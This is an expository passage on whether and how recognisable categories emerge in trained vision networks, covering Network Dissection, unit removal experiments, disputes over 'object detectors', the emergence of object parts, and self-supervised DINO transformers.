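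The same example shows that large categories are at a disadvantage. If walls filled 25,000 pixels, a unit that marked 500 pixels, all of them on walls, would score 500/25,000, or 0.02, and miss the 0.04 cut-off. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off alters the number of detectors but leaves the ranking of the networks stable. A stable ranking is enough for comparing networks, but not for checking a forecast of which categories appear.

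Bau and colleagues also asked people to judge the labels. For fifth-layer units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels and 91 per cent of labels written by other people. In the first layer the figures were 37 and 82 per cent. Some disagreements were about what to call a pattern. People described one unit as detecting windows, while its best match in Broden was the texture "chequered", so a prediction of windows would have counted as correct only under the human label.

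### Rotating a layer

Network Dissection also let Bau and colleagues test whether single units are easier to interpret than random mixtures of units. Earlier researchers had reported that the two were equally easy to interpret. If so, the bed unit would be just one of countless directions that happen to have a meaning.

Write f(x) for the 256 numbers that the late layer produces at one place in an image x, and g for everything the network does afterwards, so that the output is g(f(x)). A rotation is a matrix Q whose transpose Qᵀ undoes it, which means that QᵀQ leaves every list of numbers as it was. Now replace f(x) with Qf(x) and let the next layer begin by applying Qᵀ. The output becomes

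g(QᵀQ f(x)) = g(f(x)).

Every photograph gets the same probabilities as before, so the loss −ln p does not change. If the next layer begins with weighted sums, it needs no extra operation, because Qᵀ can be multiplied into the weights.

In a network with only two units, one for beds and one for lamps, a bed produces the responses (1, 0) and a lamp produces (0, 1). Rotating these by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), so the second new unit responds equally to beds and lamps. The same mixing across all 256 units accounts for the 80 per cent fall in detectors in the scene network. Partial rotations caused smaller losses. The old claim that any direction is as meaningful as a unit therefore does not hold, at least for concepts in Broden.

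In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the full rotation ten times on a scene network and an object network, and the number of detectors dropped in both. To test whether a network could learn from rotated features, they also froze the lower layers of a scene network and retrained the upper ones from scratch. Accuracy reached 51.9 per cent with the original features and 51.7 per cent with the rotated ones.

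The value of the objective therefore does not determine which unit represents which category, or even whether beds have a dedicated unit. At best, one could predict directions in activation space from the loss alone.

Something else must explain why training aligns categories with units, and the architecture is one candidate. A layer that ends in a ReLU cannot output a negative value such as the −0.71 in the example, so an ordinary AlexNet could not reach the rotated version without an added step. The ReLU also acts on each unit separately, which makes the units different from other directions. The drop in detectors under batch normalisation further suggests that the architecture matters.

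### Removing units

Even so, a network that has a unit for beds or snow may depend on it. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, tested this in VGG-16, a deeper convolutional network trained on 365 kinds of scene. They first labelled the 512 units of its last convolutional layer. They marked the top 1 per cent of responses, instead of the top 0.5 per cent as in 2017, and compared them with 1,825 concepts outlined by another network instead of by people. The layer had detectors for 51 classes of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, there were detectors for only 28 classes of object but 25 parts. These counts are not comparable with those from 2017, because the threshold and the vocabulary both changed. The network that drew the outlines was also far from perfect, with an average IoU of only 23.4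 per cent on objects.

Bau and colleagues removed a unit by setting its output to zero everywhere and leaving the rest of the network unchanged. They measured how well the network could distinguish one kind of scene from all the others, in a balanced test where guessing gives 50 per cent. For ski resorts, the intact network scored 81.4 per cent. Removing the four most important units for ski resorts lowered this to 64.0 per cent, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5 per cent. Accuracy over all 365 scenes fell only from 53.3 to 52.6 per cent. When they kept those 20 units and removed the other 492, the network still scored 77.7 per cent on ski resorts, although its accuracy over all scenes was very low. Other scenes gave similar results, averaging 53.0 per cent after each scene's 20 most important units were removed.

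The four most important units for ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Bau and colleagues chose these units by how much their removal impaired recognition of ski resorts, without regard to their labels. Because the labels name things found at ski resorts, they are some evidence that the network combines such categories to recognise one. The evidence is indirect, because zeroing the snow unit also removes its responses to things other than snow.

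They also found that units important for many kinds of scene match a named concept more closely than units important for one scene or none. A forecaster could use this by giving higher probabilities to objects that are useful clues in many scenes.

Some categories arise in networks trained without labels. Bau and colleagues applied the same analysis to generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images from random numbers. In a network trained on unlabelled kitchen photographs, one layer had 19 units that matched objects and 41 that matched parts of objects. In a similar network that produced pictures of churches, removing 20 units that matched trees cut the number of tree pixels by 53.3 per cent.

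### The Monarch butterfly unit

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, argue that units like these should not be called object detectors. They recorded how units in the object-trained AlexNet responded to 721,536 photographs that the network had named correctly. One unit in a late layer would count as a Monarch butterfly detector by the 2015 standard, because 59 of the 60 images that activated it most strongly show Monarchs, a precision of 0.98. But those 59 are only 5 per cent of the 1,241 Monarchs in the collection. The unit did not respond at all to 72 of the Monarchs.

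Lowering the threshold includes more Monarch butterflies but also more other images. Gale and colleagues looked for the threshold with the highest informedness, which is the share of Monarch images above the threshold minus the share of other images above it. The highest informedness for this unit was 0.82. They report that over 99 per cent of the images above the corresponding threshold were not Monarchs.

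Much of that figure comes from the rarity of Monarchs, which the other images outnumber by about 580 to 1. A threshold that caught 90 per cent of the Monarchs and only 8 per cent of the other images would let through about 1,100 Monarchs and 58,000 other images, so 98 per cent of the images above it would be something else. Even a fairly accurate medical test for a rare disease produces many false alarms for the same reason.

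The Monarch unit is also a poor test of emergence, because "Monarch butterfly" is one of ImageNet's labels. Gale and colleagues provide a better test with units that Network Dissection had identified as bus detectors, two of them from networks trained on scenes. On average, these units responded more strongly to buses than to other images, but none reached a precision of 0.75.

One reply is that selectivity is a matter of degree. VGG-16 has a unit for aeroplanes, although its scene labels include only places, such as "runway" and "hangar". Bau and colleagues tested this unit on ImageNet photographs and found that a simple threshold separated aeroplanes from other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6 per cent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of aeroplanes above the threshold and the share of other images below it, which equals (1 + informedness) / 2. The Monarch unit's informedness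 of 0.82 therefore gives it a balanced accuracy of 91 per cent. By this measure, the unit that Gale and colleagues reject is better at its category than the one that Bau and colleagues present as an aeroplane detector. The two groups' disagreement is about what to call such units, since they largely agree about how units behave.

Gale and colleagues say that how selective a unit must be to count as an "object detector" is a matter of terminology. They accept that some units respond to unknown features weakly correlated with an object, and that removing the most selective units tends to harm the matching category more than others, but they don't think this pattern of damage justifies the name. The ski resort result does not refute that view, since a unit can contribute to an answer without being reliable alone.

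The bed unit may be an unusually good example. Zhou and colleagues measured average precision, which reflects both misses and false alarms, for the objects they had found in the late layer. Beds scored 81 per cent, but sofas scored 36 and wardrobes 13.

| Measure | Example | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Precision on the 60 strongest images | Monarch unit, 0.98 | A very strong response usually means that the category is present |
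| Share of the category above that threshold | Monarch unit, 0.05 | The unit misses most members of the category at this threshold |
| Balanced accuracy | Aeroplane unit, 85.6 per cent | The unit carries information about the category over a wide range of responses |
| IoU | Aeroplane unit, 0.09 | Strong responses overlap with the category's place in the image, though only partly |
| Removal | Ski resorts, from 81.4 to 64.0 per cent without four units | The network uses these units to recognise the scene |

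A forecast that a network will contain "a bed detector" could therefore be right by one of these measures and wrong by another. The evidence is much stronger for the prediction that some unit will respond most strongly to beds than for the prediction that some unit will respond only to beds.

### Newer checks on the labels

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compared 18 ways of scoring how well a label fits a unit. The researchers reasoned that a good score should fall if the label becomes too narrow or too broad. They imitated a label that is too narrow by deleting half of the images marked as showing the concept, and one that is too broad by adding random images until the number marked had doubled.

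Rating only a unit's strongest images failed because the score never fell when Oikarinen and colleagues added wrong images. In their example, a unit responds to two dogs and a cat but not to a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. The labels "pet" and "animal" both fit the unit's three strongest images, but IoU gives "pet" a score of 1 and "animal" a score of 0.5. IoU was one of only five measures that passed both tests. Another was the ordinary correlation between a unit's responses and the presence of the concept. This favours IoU, which Network Dissection uses, over the precision used in 2015, although Oikarinen and colleagues regard passing as a minimum requirement, not proof that a measure is reliable.

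The labels also look weaker under better measures. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested five labelling methods on 100 random units in each of two networks trained on ImageNet. People judged whether each label applied to images from the whole range of a unit's responses, not only the strongest. The average correlation between label and response ranged from 0.12 to 0.19 across the methods. Even a correlation of 0.19 means the label accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation in the unit's response.

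Some of this weakness comes from the raters, who were wrong about 13 per cent of the time in a pilot study. Some of it comes from giving each unit a single concept. In an automated comparison on one of the networks, allowing labels to combine several concepts (about four on average) raised one method's correlation from 0.18 to 0.29. Network Dissection scored only 0.12 on that network and 0.03 on the other. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that it scored low because Broden lacks the animal species that matter in ImageNet, and note that it might do better on scene networks. The low scores therefore do not directly overturn the results for beds and lamps, but they are a reason to doubt any list of categories that rests on one word per unit.

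Many newer methods avoid human raters by generating test images. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes one such check, in which an image generator draws pictures of the label, and the unit should respond strongly to them if the label is good. This can catch a label that is unrelated to the unit, but it is less good at catching one that is too narrow. If a unit responds to all beds, it will also respond strongly to pictures of bunk beds, so "bunk bed" will look like a good label. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng found this bias in evaluations that rely on generated images.

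### Features without a name

Some features have no everyday name. A high-low frequency detector, for example, responds where fine detail on one side meets a smooth area on the other, as at the edge of a sharp object in front of a blurred background. Such a feature could help a network find the outlines of objects. However, every concept in Broden corresponds to an English word, and Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit will score badly if it matches a concept the collection lacks. A low score can therefore mean either that a unit has no clear meaning or that its meaning is missing from Broden.

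Network Dissection has found units that no single word seems to describe. In GoogLeNet, another convolutional network trained on scenes, one unit responds to both horses and dogs, and another to white ellipsoids and jet aircraft. Zhou and colleagues had anticipated this difficulty in 2015, when they pointed out that the parts of a face that have names, such as the eyes, nose and mouth, might not be the most useful ones for recognising it.

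A larger vocabulary solves part of the problem. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) let a language model propose labels freely. An image generator makes pictures of each proposed label, the network under study processes them, and the language model uses the unit's responses to make its next proposal. After ten rounds, the language model also tries a more general label that covers the best ones so far. For one unit, the proposals went from "pool table" to "weightlifting" to "physical exercise". On average, about a quarter of the concepts found this way were missing from the predefined vocabularies.

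The new labels may be inaccurate. Pictures generated from them activated the units more strongly than control images in well over 90 per cent of comparisons, but this kind of test favours narrow labels. Zaigrajew and colleagues also used another model to score how well each image matched a unit's label, then correlated those scores with the unit's responses. The correlations averaged only about 0.03 to 0.08, and an older method did better on the two scene networks. The language model can propose "physical exercise" where a fixed list offers only "pool table", but it must express every proposal in words, so a feature that nobody can describe would still go unlabelled.

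## Comparison: convolutional networks trained for different tasks

Broden's vocabulary has the same gaps for every network, so researchers can still use it to compare networks trained for different tasks. Bau and colleagues made such a comparison and proposed that the units that emerge represent concepts the network needs for its task. If they are right, researchers could predict a network's categories by working out which concepts its task requires.

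Predicting categories from what a task "requires" is difficult because very few categories are strictly necessary. Before training, a forecaster can only judge which categories would help, and people can disagree about that.

### Scene names, object names and captions

In the longer version of the Network Dissection study, Zhou and colleagues compared five architectures trained to name either scenes or objects. They counted how many concepts had a detector in the last convolutional layer. Scene training produced detectors for more concepts than object training did. As in 2015, they attribute this to scenes being made up of objects. Among the AlexNets, the highest count came from a network trained on 1.6 million photographs from 365 scene categories.

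The result fits the hypothesis, but the networks were trained on different photographs as well as for different objectives, as in the 2015 comparison. A network trained on the scene photographs would be shown more beds and lamps whatever its objective. Broden may also be biased towards the scene networks, because many of its labels come from a collection of scenes with outlined objects.

Zhou and colleagues added a third task, writing captions. They trained a convolutional network from scratch together with a language network, using photographs that each had five descriptions written by people. Many object detectors emerged. This is weaker support than it seems, because captions contain the names of objects. If the word "dog" appears in the captions, a dog detector is hardly an emergent category, and one could predict it by assuming that networks represent whatever is named in their labels.

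### Training without labels

Self-supervised networks are a better test because their targets contain no object names. Zhou and colleagues examined 12 of them. Their training tasks included reassembling the shuffled pieces of an image, filling in a missing region, putting video frames in order, working out how the camera had moved, and predicting the sound that goes with a picture. All but one used AlexNet or a similar architecture. The networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors.

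The sound network is the most interesting for prediction because one can infer particular objects from its objective. In *Learning Sight from Sound*, Owens, Wu and colleagues (2017) took 1.8 million frames from 360,000 videos and summarised a few seconds of sound around each frame in 502 numbers, such as the average level in each frequency band. They grouped the summaries into 30 clusters and trained the network to predict the cluster of each frame's sound from the frame alone. One cluster contained mostly crowds of people talking, and another mostly water.

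Owens and colleagues say that a network trained to predict sound might be expected to learn about things with distinctive noises, such as people, cars and flowing water. Using Network Dissection, Bau and colleagues found some object and part detectors in the network, and they suggest that recognising people and cars helps predict the sound. The expectation comes close to deriving categories from an objective, but it was not an advance prediction, because Owens and colleagues state it in the same paper as their results, and an earlier version, *Ambient Sound Provides Supervision for Visual Learning* (2016), had already reported object detectors.

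The reasoning also leaves the exact category open. Owens and colleagues write that a network must detect water "or its close correlates, such as sand" to recognise frames that go with the sound of waves. Someone who knew only the objective could not tell which the network would use. The photographs might make this predictable if beaches without visible water were common enough in them to make sand a poor clue.

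### The colourisation network

Bau and colleagues proposed their hypothesis immediately after describing a network that adds colour to grey photographs. Almost no colour detectors emerged in it, even though its whole objective is to predict colour. They connect this with the lack of colour in its training images.

Zhang, Isola and Efros (2016), in *Colorful Image Colorization*, describe how the training works. They separate each photograph into a lightness value and two colour values per pixel. The network receives only the lightness. They divide the possible colours into 313 bins, and for every pixel the network gives each bin a probability. Leaving aside a small amount of smoothing between neighbouring bins, the loss is

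L = −Σ v ln p,

where the sum runs over the pixels, p is the probability that the network gives to the correct bin, and v is a weight that is larger for rare colours. Without the weight, the dull colours of clouds, pavements and walls would dominate the loss. For a colour that makes up a share f of all pixels, v is proportional to 1/(f/2 + 1/626). A pixel whose colour makes up 0.01 per cent of the total therefore counts about 31 times as much as one whose colour makes up 10 per cent.

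Someone who knew only this objective might well predict units for red, green and blue, and would apparently be wrong. Someone who also knew that the input was grey could do better, since no unit can read a colour directly from a grey image. The example therefore supports the claim that the objective and the images together predict the categories, and counts against the claim that the objective alone is enough.

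This result is also poor support for the hypothesis about what a task requires. If green and blue units had appeared, researchers could have said that a network must represent colours to predict them. Colours are the training targets, so they would not have been emergent categories anyway.

The scarcity of colour detectors may also be partly due to how they were measured. Bau and colleagues looked only at the fifth layer, where colour units are uncommon even in networks that see colour. In the scene network, 36 of the 57 first-layer units that people could interpret responded to colours, compared with 12 of 194 in the fifth layer. Network Dissection also marks only a unit's strongest responses, which lowers the scores for large categories. A colour that fills more than 12.5 per cent of the pixels can't reach the 0.04 cut-off. Zhou and colleagues confirm that marking more of the responses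 gives more units a colour label.

A unit could also carry information about colour without being labelled as a colour unit. Grass is usually green, so a unit that responds to the texture of grass gives later layers evidence of green, but it might be labelled only "grass".

Researchers even disagreed about whether colourisation requires a network to recognise objects. *Learning Representations for Automatic Colorization* (2016) argues that a system must identify and locate things in an image, such as faces, cars and plants. Zhang and colleagues mention both the meaning of a scene and its surface textures as clues to colour. When Bau and colleagues examined the colourisation network a year later, they found mostly texture detectors, along with some for people's heads. They called the texture detectors unsurprising, because recognising textures might be enough for the task.

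All of these views are reasonable, but the one that best fits the results came after the results were known. The earlier argument may still be correct about what good colourisation requires. Zhang and colleagues report that their network often confused red with blue and gave complicated indoor scenes a sepia tone. A better network might need to recognise more objects. A forecaster would therefore have to predict both what the task demands and how well the network will perform it.

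### The same objective with different detectors

Networks trained on the same task and images can have different detectors despite nearly equal accuracy, so the task alone does not determine the categories. Three AlexNets with different random starts had similar numbers of detectors, but changes to the training procedure or the architecture had larger effects. For example, Bau and colleagues trained the scene network without dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network can't depend too heavily on any of them. Accuracy fell only from 50.0 to 49.2 per cent, but the network had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors.

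Batch normalisation reduced the number of detectors while slightly raising accuracy. Bau and colleagues suspect that it lets training rotate the axes of a layer more easily. If so, batch normalisation may have removed the single unit that detected beds while leaving a direction in the layer's activation space that still represents them.

Batch normalisation also complicates the comparison between tasks. Owens and colleagues used it in their sound network, as did Zhang and colleagues in their colourisation network, but the standard scene network had none. Some of the shortage of object detectors in self-supervised networks may therefore come from the architecture. One could test this by training a scene network and a sound network, both with batch normalisation, and comparing their detectors.

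Single units can also understate how much a layer represents. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, studied VGG-16 trained to classify ImageNet objects. They showed it pictures of one kind of vehicle and grouped the image locations where a layer's units responded in a similar pattern. They then used each group as a detector that fires wherever the pattern is close to the group's average. For 35 car parts, the best group had a mean average precision of 53 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for the best single unit.

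The starting weights can also affect which categories arise. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet that had learned to name objects and trained it further to name scenes. It reached almost the same accuracy as a network trained on scenes from the start, but 139 of the 256 units in its fifth layer kept their labels. Two units that had detected dogs came to detect horses and cows, which appear in scenes such as pastures, and a unit for white dogs came to detect waterfalls. In 96 of the 117 units that changed, the new concept had a similar shape, texture or colour to the old one.

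What an individual unit detects therefore depends partly on what it detected before, which nobody could infer from the final objective. The layer as a whole might still detect much the same categories as one trained only on scenes, because other units could have come to detect the missing concepts.

### Searching for the parts of objects

A network trained to name cars is given labels for whole cars but not for their wheels. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, looked for 105 parts of 16 kinds of object, using photographs in which people had outlined the parts. They tested an AlexNet trained first to name ImageNet objects and then to detect objects, which means deciding which of 20 kinds of object, if any, a region of an image contains.

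They turned each unit into a part detector by treating every local peak in its activation map as a possible detection, with stronger responses giving higher confidence. The patch of image that drives a late unit is much larger than a part such as a cat's ear, so they fitted a small linear model for each pair of unit and part to move and resize the patch to fit the part. They counted a detection as correct if the resulting box had an IoU of at least 0.4 with a box around the real part.

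Several units may respond to different views of the same part. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues therefore used a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on natural selection, to find the combination of units with the highest average precision for each part. In the fifth layer, the best single unit had a mean average precision of 6.1 per cent without the adjusted boxes and 19.0 per cent with them. The selected combinations raised this to 24.2 per cent. Using all 256 units gave only 9.2 per cent, because the irrelevant ones produced many false alarms.

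The researchers deliberately made the test easy by showing the network only the region around the relevant object and using photographs it had seen in training. They counted a part as having emerged if its best combination exceeded an average precision of 30 per cent. Only 34 of the 105 parts met this threshold, mostly large ones such as torsos or distinctive ones such as wheels. Headlights, eyes and tails generally did not.

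Even 34 may be too many. In the first layer, which responds only to edges, colours and other simple patterns, the best single unit had an average precision of 73 per cent for the body of a bottle and 49 per cent for a horse's torso. No first-layer unit can recognise a torso, but a horse's torso fills much of a picture cropped to the horse, so the linear model could place a good box around it after almost any response. Some of the large parts that pass in the fifth layer may have passed partly for the same reason.

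Other criteria gave higher counts. For 71 parts, a combination of units found more than half of the examples if false alarms were ignored. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also showed two expert annotators the ten images of each kind of object that most strongly activated each unit, for a total of 4,096 sets. The annotators named a part if the unit responded to it in at least seven of the ten images. By this standard, 59 of the 105 parts emerged.

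The annotators also found 29 parts missing from the list, including bicycle spokes, car grilles and horses' bellies. One unit responded to the wheels of cars, the legs of cows and the paws of cats. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that it detects something people aren't aware of. That something might be the place where an object meets the ground, but a forecaster would have had to think of that category beforehand.

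### Which units the network relies on

For a given kind of object, 18 of the 256 units (7 per cent) responded to one of its parts. Another 3 per cent responded to background such as grass or sky, and 10 per cent to other things, such as colours or groups of parts. The annotators found no consistent meaning for 78 per cent of the units.

These proportions were different among the units that matter most for recognition. The researchers removed each unit in turn and measured how far the score of the correct object fell on average. For each kind of object, about nine units had an unusually large effect, and 40 per cent of these responded to a part. Removing the nine units together lowered the average score of 69.2 by 48.6 points, while removing the other 247 or so lowered it by 28.8.

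This is good evidence that the network uses parts to recognise objects, and it supports the idea that tasks favour useful categories. But 40 per cent of nine is about four, so roughly 14 of the 18 units that respond to an object's parts have little effect on recognising that object when removed one at a time. Some of the 14 may help with other objects. Some may be duplicates, so the network can still detect the same part when one is removed. Others may be unnecessary, in which case a forecaster who listed only useful parts would miss them.

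Most of the other 60 per cent of the influential units responded to background, to a piece of a part, to several parts together, or to nothing the annotators could identify. So even a perfect account of which image patterns are useful for recognising a bicycle might not produce a list with names such as "wheel" and "saddle".

### Parts after different kinds of training

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues then repeated the search in networks that were trained differently. The table gives the mean average precision (in per cent) over the 105 parts for the best combinations in each layer.

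| Training of the AlexNet | Third layer | Fourth layer | Fifth layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object names, then object detection | 19.1 | 21.1 | 24.2 |
| Object names only | 20.0 | 21.5 | 23.2 |
| Scene names only | 17.5 | 17.6 | 18.1 |
| Object detection only | 14.5 | 16.2 | 18.2 |

They say they expected the first three networks to come in this order. The boxes around objects in the detection data would make parts easier to learn, because each object appears at a similar size and position. A network that names scenes can rely on background such as water and sky, so it would have less need for object parts. They conclude that a network seems to learn parts to the degree that its task requires them.

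The paper's reasons for expecting this order do not depend on the results, which counts in its favor. But the expectation appears in the same paper as the results, with no dated record to show that it came first. It also covers only the order of the three networks, which a random guess would get right one time in six. The full order holds only in the fifth layer. In the third and fourth layers, the network trained only on object names did slightly better than the one with detection training.

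The one-point gap between naming and detecting objects is also hard to interpret, because the detection network had all the naming network's training plus more, and the test used photographs from that additional training. The same comparison in VGG-16 gave a larger gap, 26.1 against 22.1 per cent, so the effect of the objective depends on the architecture.

The scene network's low score is more informative, particularly beside the Network Dissection results. Scene training produced the most detectors across all kinds of concept combined, but its detectors for object parts were poor. If one network had learned better features overall, it should have done better on both measures. The pattern makes more sense if training to name scenes favours detectors for whole objects, while training to name objects favours detectors for their parts. However, each test picture showed a single object, as ImageNet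 photographs typically do, so the scene network may have done badly partly because the pictures were unlike its training images.

The network in the last row of the table had the same objective as the one in the top row, but it started from random weights and saw only the smaller collection of detection photographs. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues think that this collection was too small to train the network properly. It scored 18.2 per cent, 6.0 points below the network with ImageNet training. The difference between object detection and scene naming is 6.1 points, so leaving out the large set of photographs mattered about as much as changing the task. The objective shared by the two detection networks would have given no reason to expect any difference between them.

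### Useful parts or large parts

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also asked why only some parts emerge. They blacked out one part at a time in the photographs and used the drop in the correct object's score to measure how useful the part was for recognition. Across the parts, usefulness correlated with average precision, their measure of emergence, at 0.65. They present this as the first proper quantitative evidence that useful parts emerge more than others.

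The 0.65 correlation between usefulness and emergence could be due to part size, even if usefulness had no effect of its own. The average size of a part, relative to its object, had a correlation of 0.87 with usefulness and 0.7 with emergence.

A partial correlation estimates how closely two quantities are related among cases that are equal in a third, assuming that the relations are roughly straight lines. For emergence and usefulness among parts of equal size, it is

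(0.65 − 0.7 × 0.87) / √((1 − 0.7²)(1 − 0.87²)) = 0.041 / 0.352 ≈ 0.12.

Size alone accounts for 49 per cent of the variation in emergence, and adding usefulness raises this to just under 50 per cent. Among equally useful parts, the correlation between emergence and size is about 0.36.

The figure of 0.12 is imprecise because it depends on the small difference between 0.65 and 0.609, which is very sensitive to rounding in the published correlations. If the correlation published as 0.7 was rounded from a value between 0.65 and 0.75, the partial correlation could be anywhere from about −0.04 to 0.24. With only 105 parts, chance variation adds a further uncertainty of about 0.2 in either direction. The data are therefore compatible with either no separate effect of usefulness or a moderate one.

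A small partial correlation also does not prove that usefulness is unimportant. A horse's torso may be useful because it is large, since a larger part offers more pixels of evidence and is less likely to be completely hidden. Training may then produce a torso detector because the torso is useful. In that case, size affects emergence through usefulness, and comparing only parts of equal size removes most of the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

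On the other hand, size can affect both measurements without any such cause. Blacking out a large part destroys more of the picture, including details unrelated to the part. Large parts are also easier to cover with a box that counts as correct, as the first-layer units show. If this is the main reason for the correlations, controlling for size is right. The three correlations alone cannot show which explanation is correct, and both may be partly true.

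Some small parts did emerge clearly. The wheels of bicycles and motorbikes and the heads of people take up about a fifth of the object, yet reached an average precision of around 60 per cent. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues attribute this to the parts' usefulness, and the wheel was the only bicycle part whose removal made a large difference. But they looked for this explanation after seeing which small parts had emerged.

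Even a strong link between usefulness and emergence would not have made it possible to predict the categories before training, because usefulness was measured in the trained network. The emergence of a detector could also cause its category to measure as useful. If a network happens to learn a good wheel detector and uses it to recognise bicycles, blacking out the wheels will lower its score sharply. The score of another network that relied on frames and handlebars might fall only slightly, although the wheels in the photographs would be just as informative.

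A forecaster would need a measure of usefulness that comes from the photographs and labels alone, like the count of scenes that each object identifies in the 2015 study of the scene network. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest two factors that such a measure could include when they discuss why parts differ. One is how often a part is visible, since car wheels usually are in their photographs, while bus wheels are often hidden. The other is how much the part varies, since horses' torsos look alike but those of dogs differ from breed to breed. Anyone with the outlined photographs could estimate both factors before training a network, and then test whether they are better than size at predicting which parts emerge.

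## Comparison: self-supervised transformers and the concepts that networks share

The self-supervised convolutional networks that Zhou and colleagues examined had many texture detectors but few object detectors, which made object categories look like a product of human labels. However, in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) found that a transformer trained with their self-supervised method, DINO, marked out the shapes of objects, although its training included no outlines or object names.

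### Matching crops of one photograph

DINO trains two networks with the same architecture, a student and a teacher. From each photograph it takes two large crops, which typically cover more than half of the picture, and several small ones. It also changes their colours and blurs some of them. The student processes every crop and the teacher only the large ones. Each network turns a crop into K numbers that add up to 1. For two different crops of the same photograph, the loss is

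L = −Σ pₜ ln pₛ,

where pₜ and pₛ are the teacher's and the student's values for one of the K outputs, and the sum runs over all of them. This is the cross-entropy again, with the teacher's output in place of a label. The K outputs have no meaning assigned in advance. With two outputs, a teacher at (0.9, 0.1) and a student at (0.6, 0.4) give a loss of 0.55, which falls to 0.33 if the student matches the teacher exactly.

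Gradient descent changes only the student. After each step, the teacher's weights move a fraction of the way towards the student's. This fraction starts at 0.4 per cent and shrinks during training. The two networks could reach a low loss by producing the same output for every image. To prevent this, Caron and colleagues subtract a running average from the teacher's output values, which stops one value from dominating, and then sharpen them, which stops them from all becoming equal.

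The student network may receive a crop showing only a dog's ear, yet it is trained to match the teacher's output for a crop showing most of the dog. One could therefore expect the network to represent whatever the crops of a photograph have in common. Caron and colleagues trained on ImageNet without its labels, and most ImageNet photographs centre on one object, so the crops usually share that object. Crops from photographs of cluttered rooms might share only the style of the room. Predicting that the network will learn object categories therefore depends on the training images as much as on the objective.

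### Object outlines in the attention maps

A vision transformer usually processes an extra list of numbers, called the class token, along with the lists for the patches. DINO computes its output from this token. In each layer, attention assigns every patch a weight that determines how much the patch contributes to the class token, and these weights form a map of the image. Each layer has several parallel parts called heads, and each head computes its own map.

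Caron and colleagues took attention maps from the last layer, kept the patches that together held 60 per cent of the attention weight, and compared them with hand-drawn outlines. The table gives the intersection over union (IoU) in per cent.

| Patch size | Untrained transformer | Trained on ImageNet labels | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 22.0 | 27.3 | 45.9 |
| 8 pixels | 21.8 | 23.7 | 44.7 |

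The untrained scores measure how much overlap arises without learning, since a large object overlaps with almost any map. The architecture alone therefore cannot account for DINO's outlines. The two trained networks also shared an architecture and a set of photographs, so comparing them tests the objective better than comparing scene and object networks does. The test is still imperfect because DINO's training procedure also includes its many crops.

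The gap between the objectives is much smaller on another test, in which Caron and colleagues used the patches' final numbers to follow objects from one video frame to the next. With 8-pixel patches, DINO scored 69.9 and the network trained on labels scored 66.0. The label-trained network's patches evidently carried a good deal of information about objects, even though its class token did not use that information in a way that traced their outlines.

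*Teaching Matters* (2022) examined every layer and found that networks trained with three other self-supervised objectives could produce maps that overlapped with objects about as well as DINO's. Networks trained on labels or captions did much worse in late layers but were more comparable in early and middle ones. *ViTAMINS* (2026) still describes as unclear whether object outlines are specific to DINO's kind of training, although all the methods it illustrates separate foreground from background. *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2026) examines all attention heads systematically, noting that much of the earlier analysis was qualitative. A forecast of "object outlines" would have to name the layer and the kind of map, because the ranking of objectives depends on both.

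### What the later versions changed

In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) added a second objective, which trained the student to match the teacher's output for patches hidden only from the student. They also enlarged the network to 1.1 billion parameters and the training set to 142 million photographs. Because they made these changes together, a difference between DINO and DINOv2 is weak evidence about the effect of the objective.

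Oquab and colleagues selected the new, unlabeled photographs from 1.2 billion web images, choosing those that resembled pictures in existing collections. These included ImageNet, Google Landmarks and several datasets that distinguish closely related varieties of one kind of thing. People had built those collections around named categories, so the choice of images may have introduced some human categories to the network even though the objective contained no names.

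DINOv2 performed well on many tasks, but Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found that it worked badly with LOST, a program that had used DINO to locate objects without labels. They traced the problem to about 2 per cent of the patches, whose feature vectors had roughly ten times the normal magnitude. These patches usually lay in plain background. A linear readout could recover a patch's position 41.7 per cent of the time from normal patches but only 22.8 per cent from the unusual ones. Accuracy in naming the type of aircraft in a picture was 17.1 per cent from normal patches and 79.1 per cent from the unusual ones. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network was reusing uninformative patches to store information about the whole image.

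Adding a few extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch removed the outliers from the patches. On one collection, the share of photographs in which LOST correctly located an object rose from 35.3 to 55.4 per cent, compared with 61.9 per cent for the original DINO. Registers change the architecture but not the objective, yet they had a large effect on how clearly objects stood out.

Nobody could have predicted these outliers from the objective. They appeared only in the three largest of six models and only after a third of the training, and Darcet and colleagues could not fully determine which aspects of training caused them. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) later traced them to particular neurons and removed them by editing those neurons' activity, without retraining.

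In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on what *UltraBench 2* (2026) describes as 1.689 billion images selected from public Instagram posts. In models with more than about 300 million parameters, the patch features deteriorated as training continued, and the similarity maps between patches became noisy. Siméoni and colleagues suggest that learning to understand the whole image can conflict with the quality of the local features.

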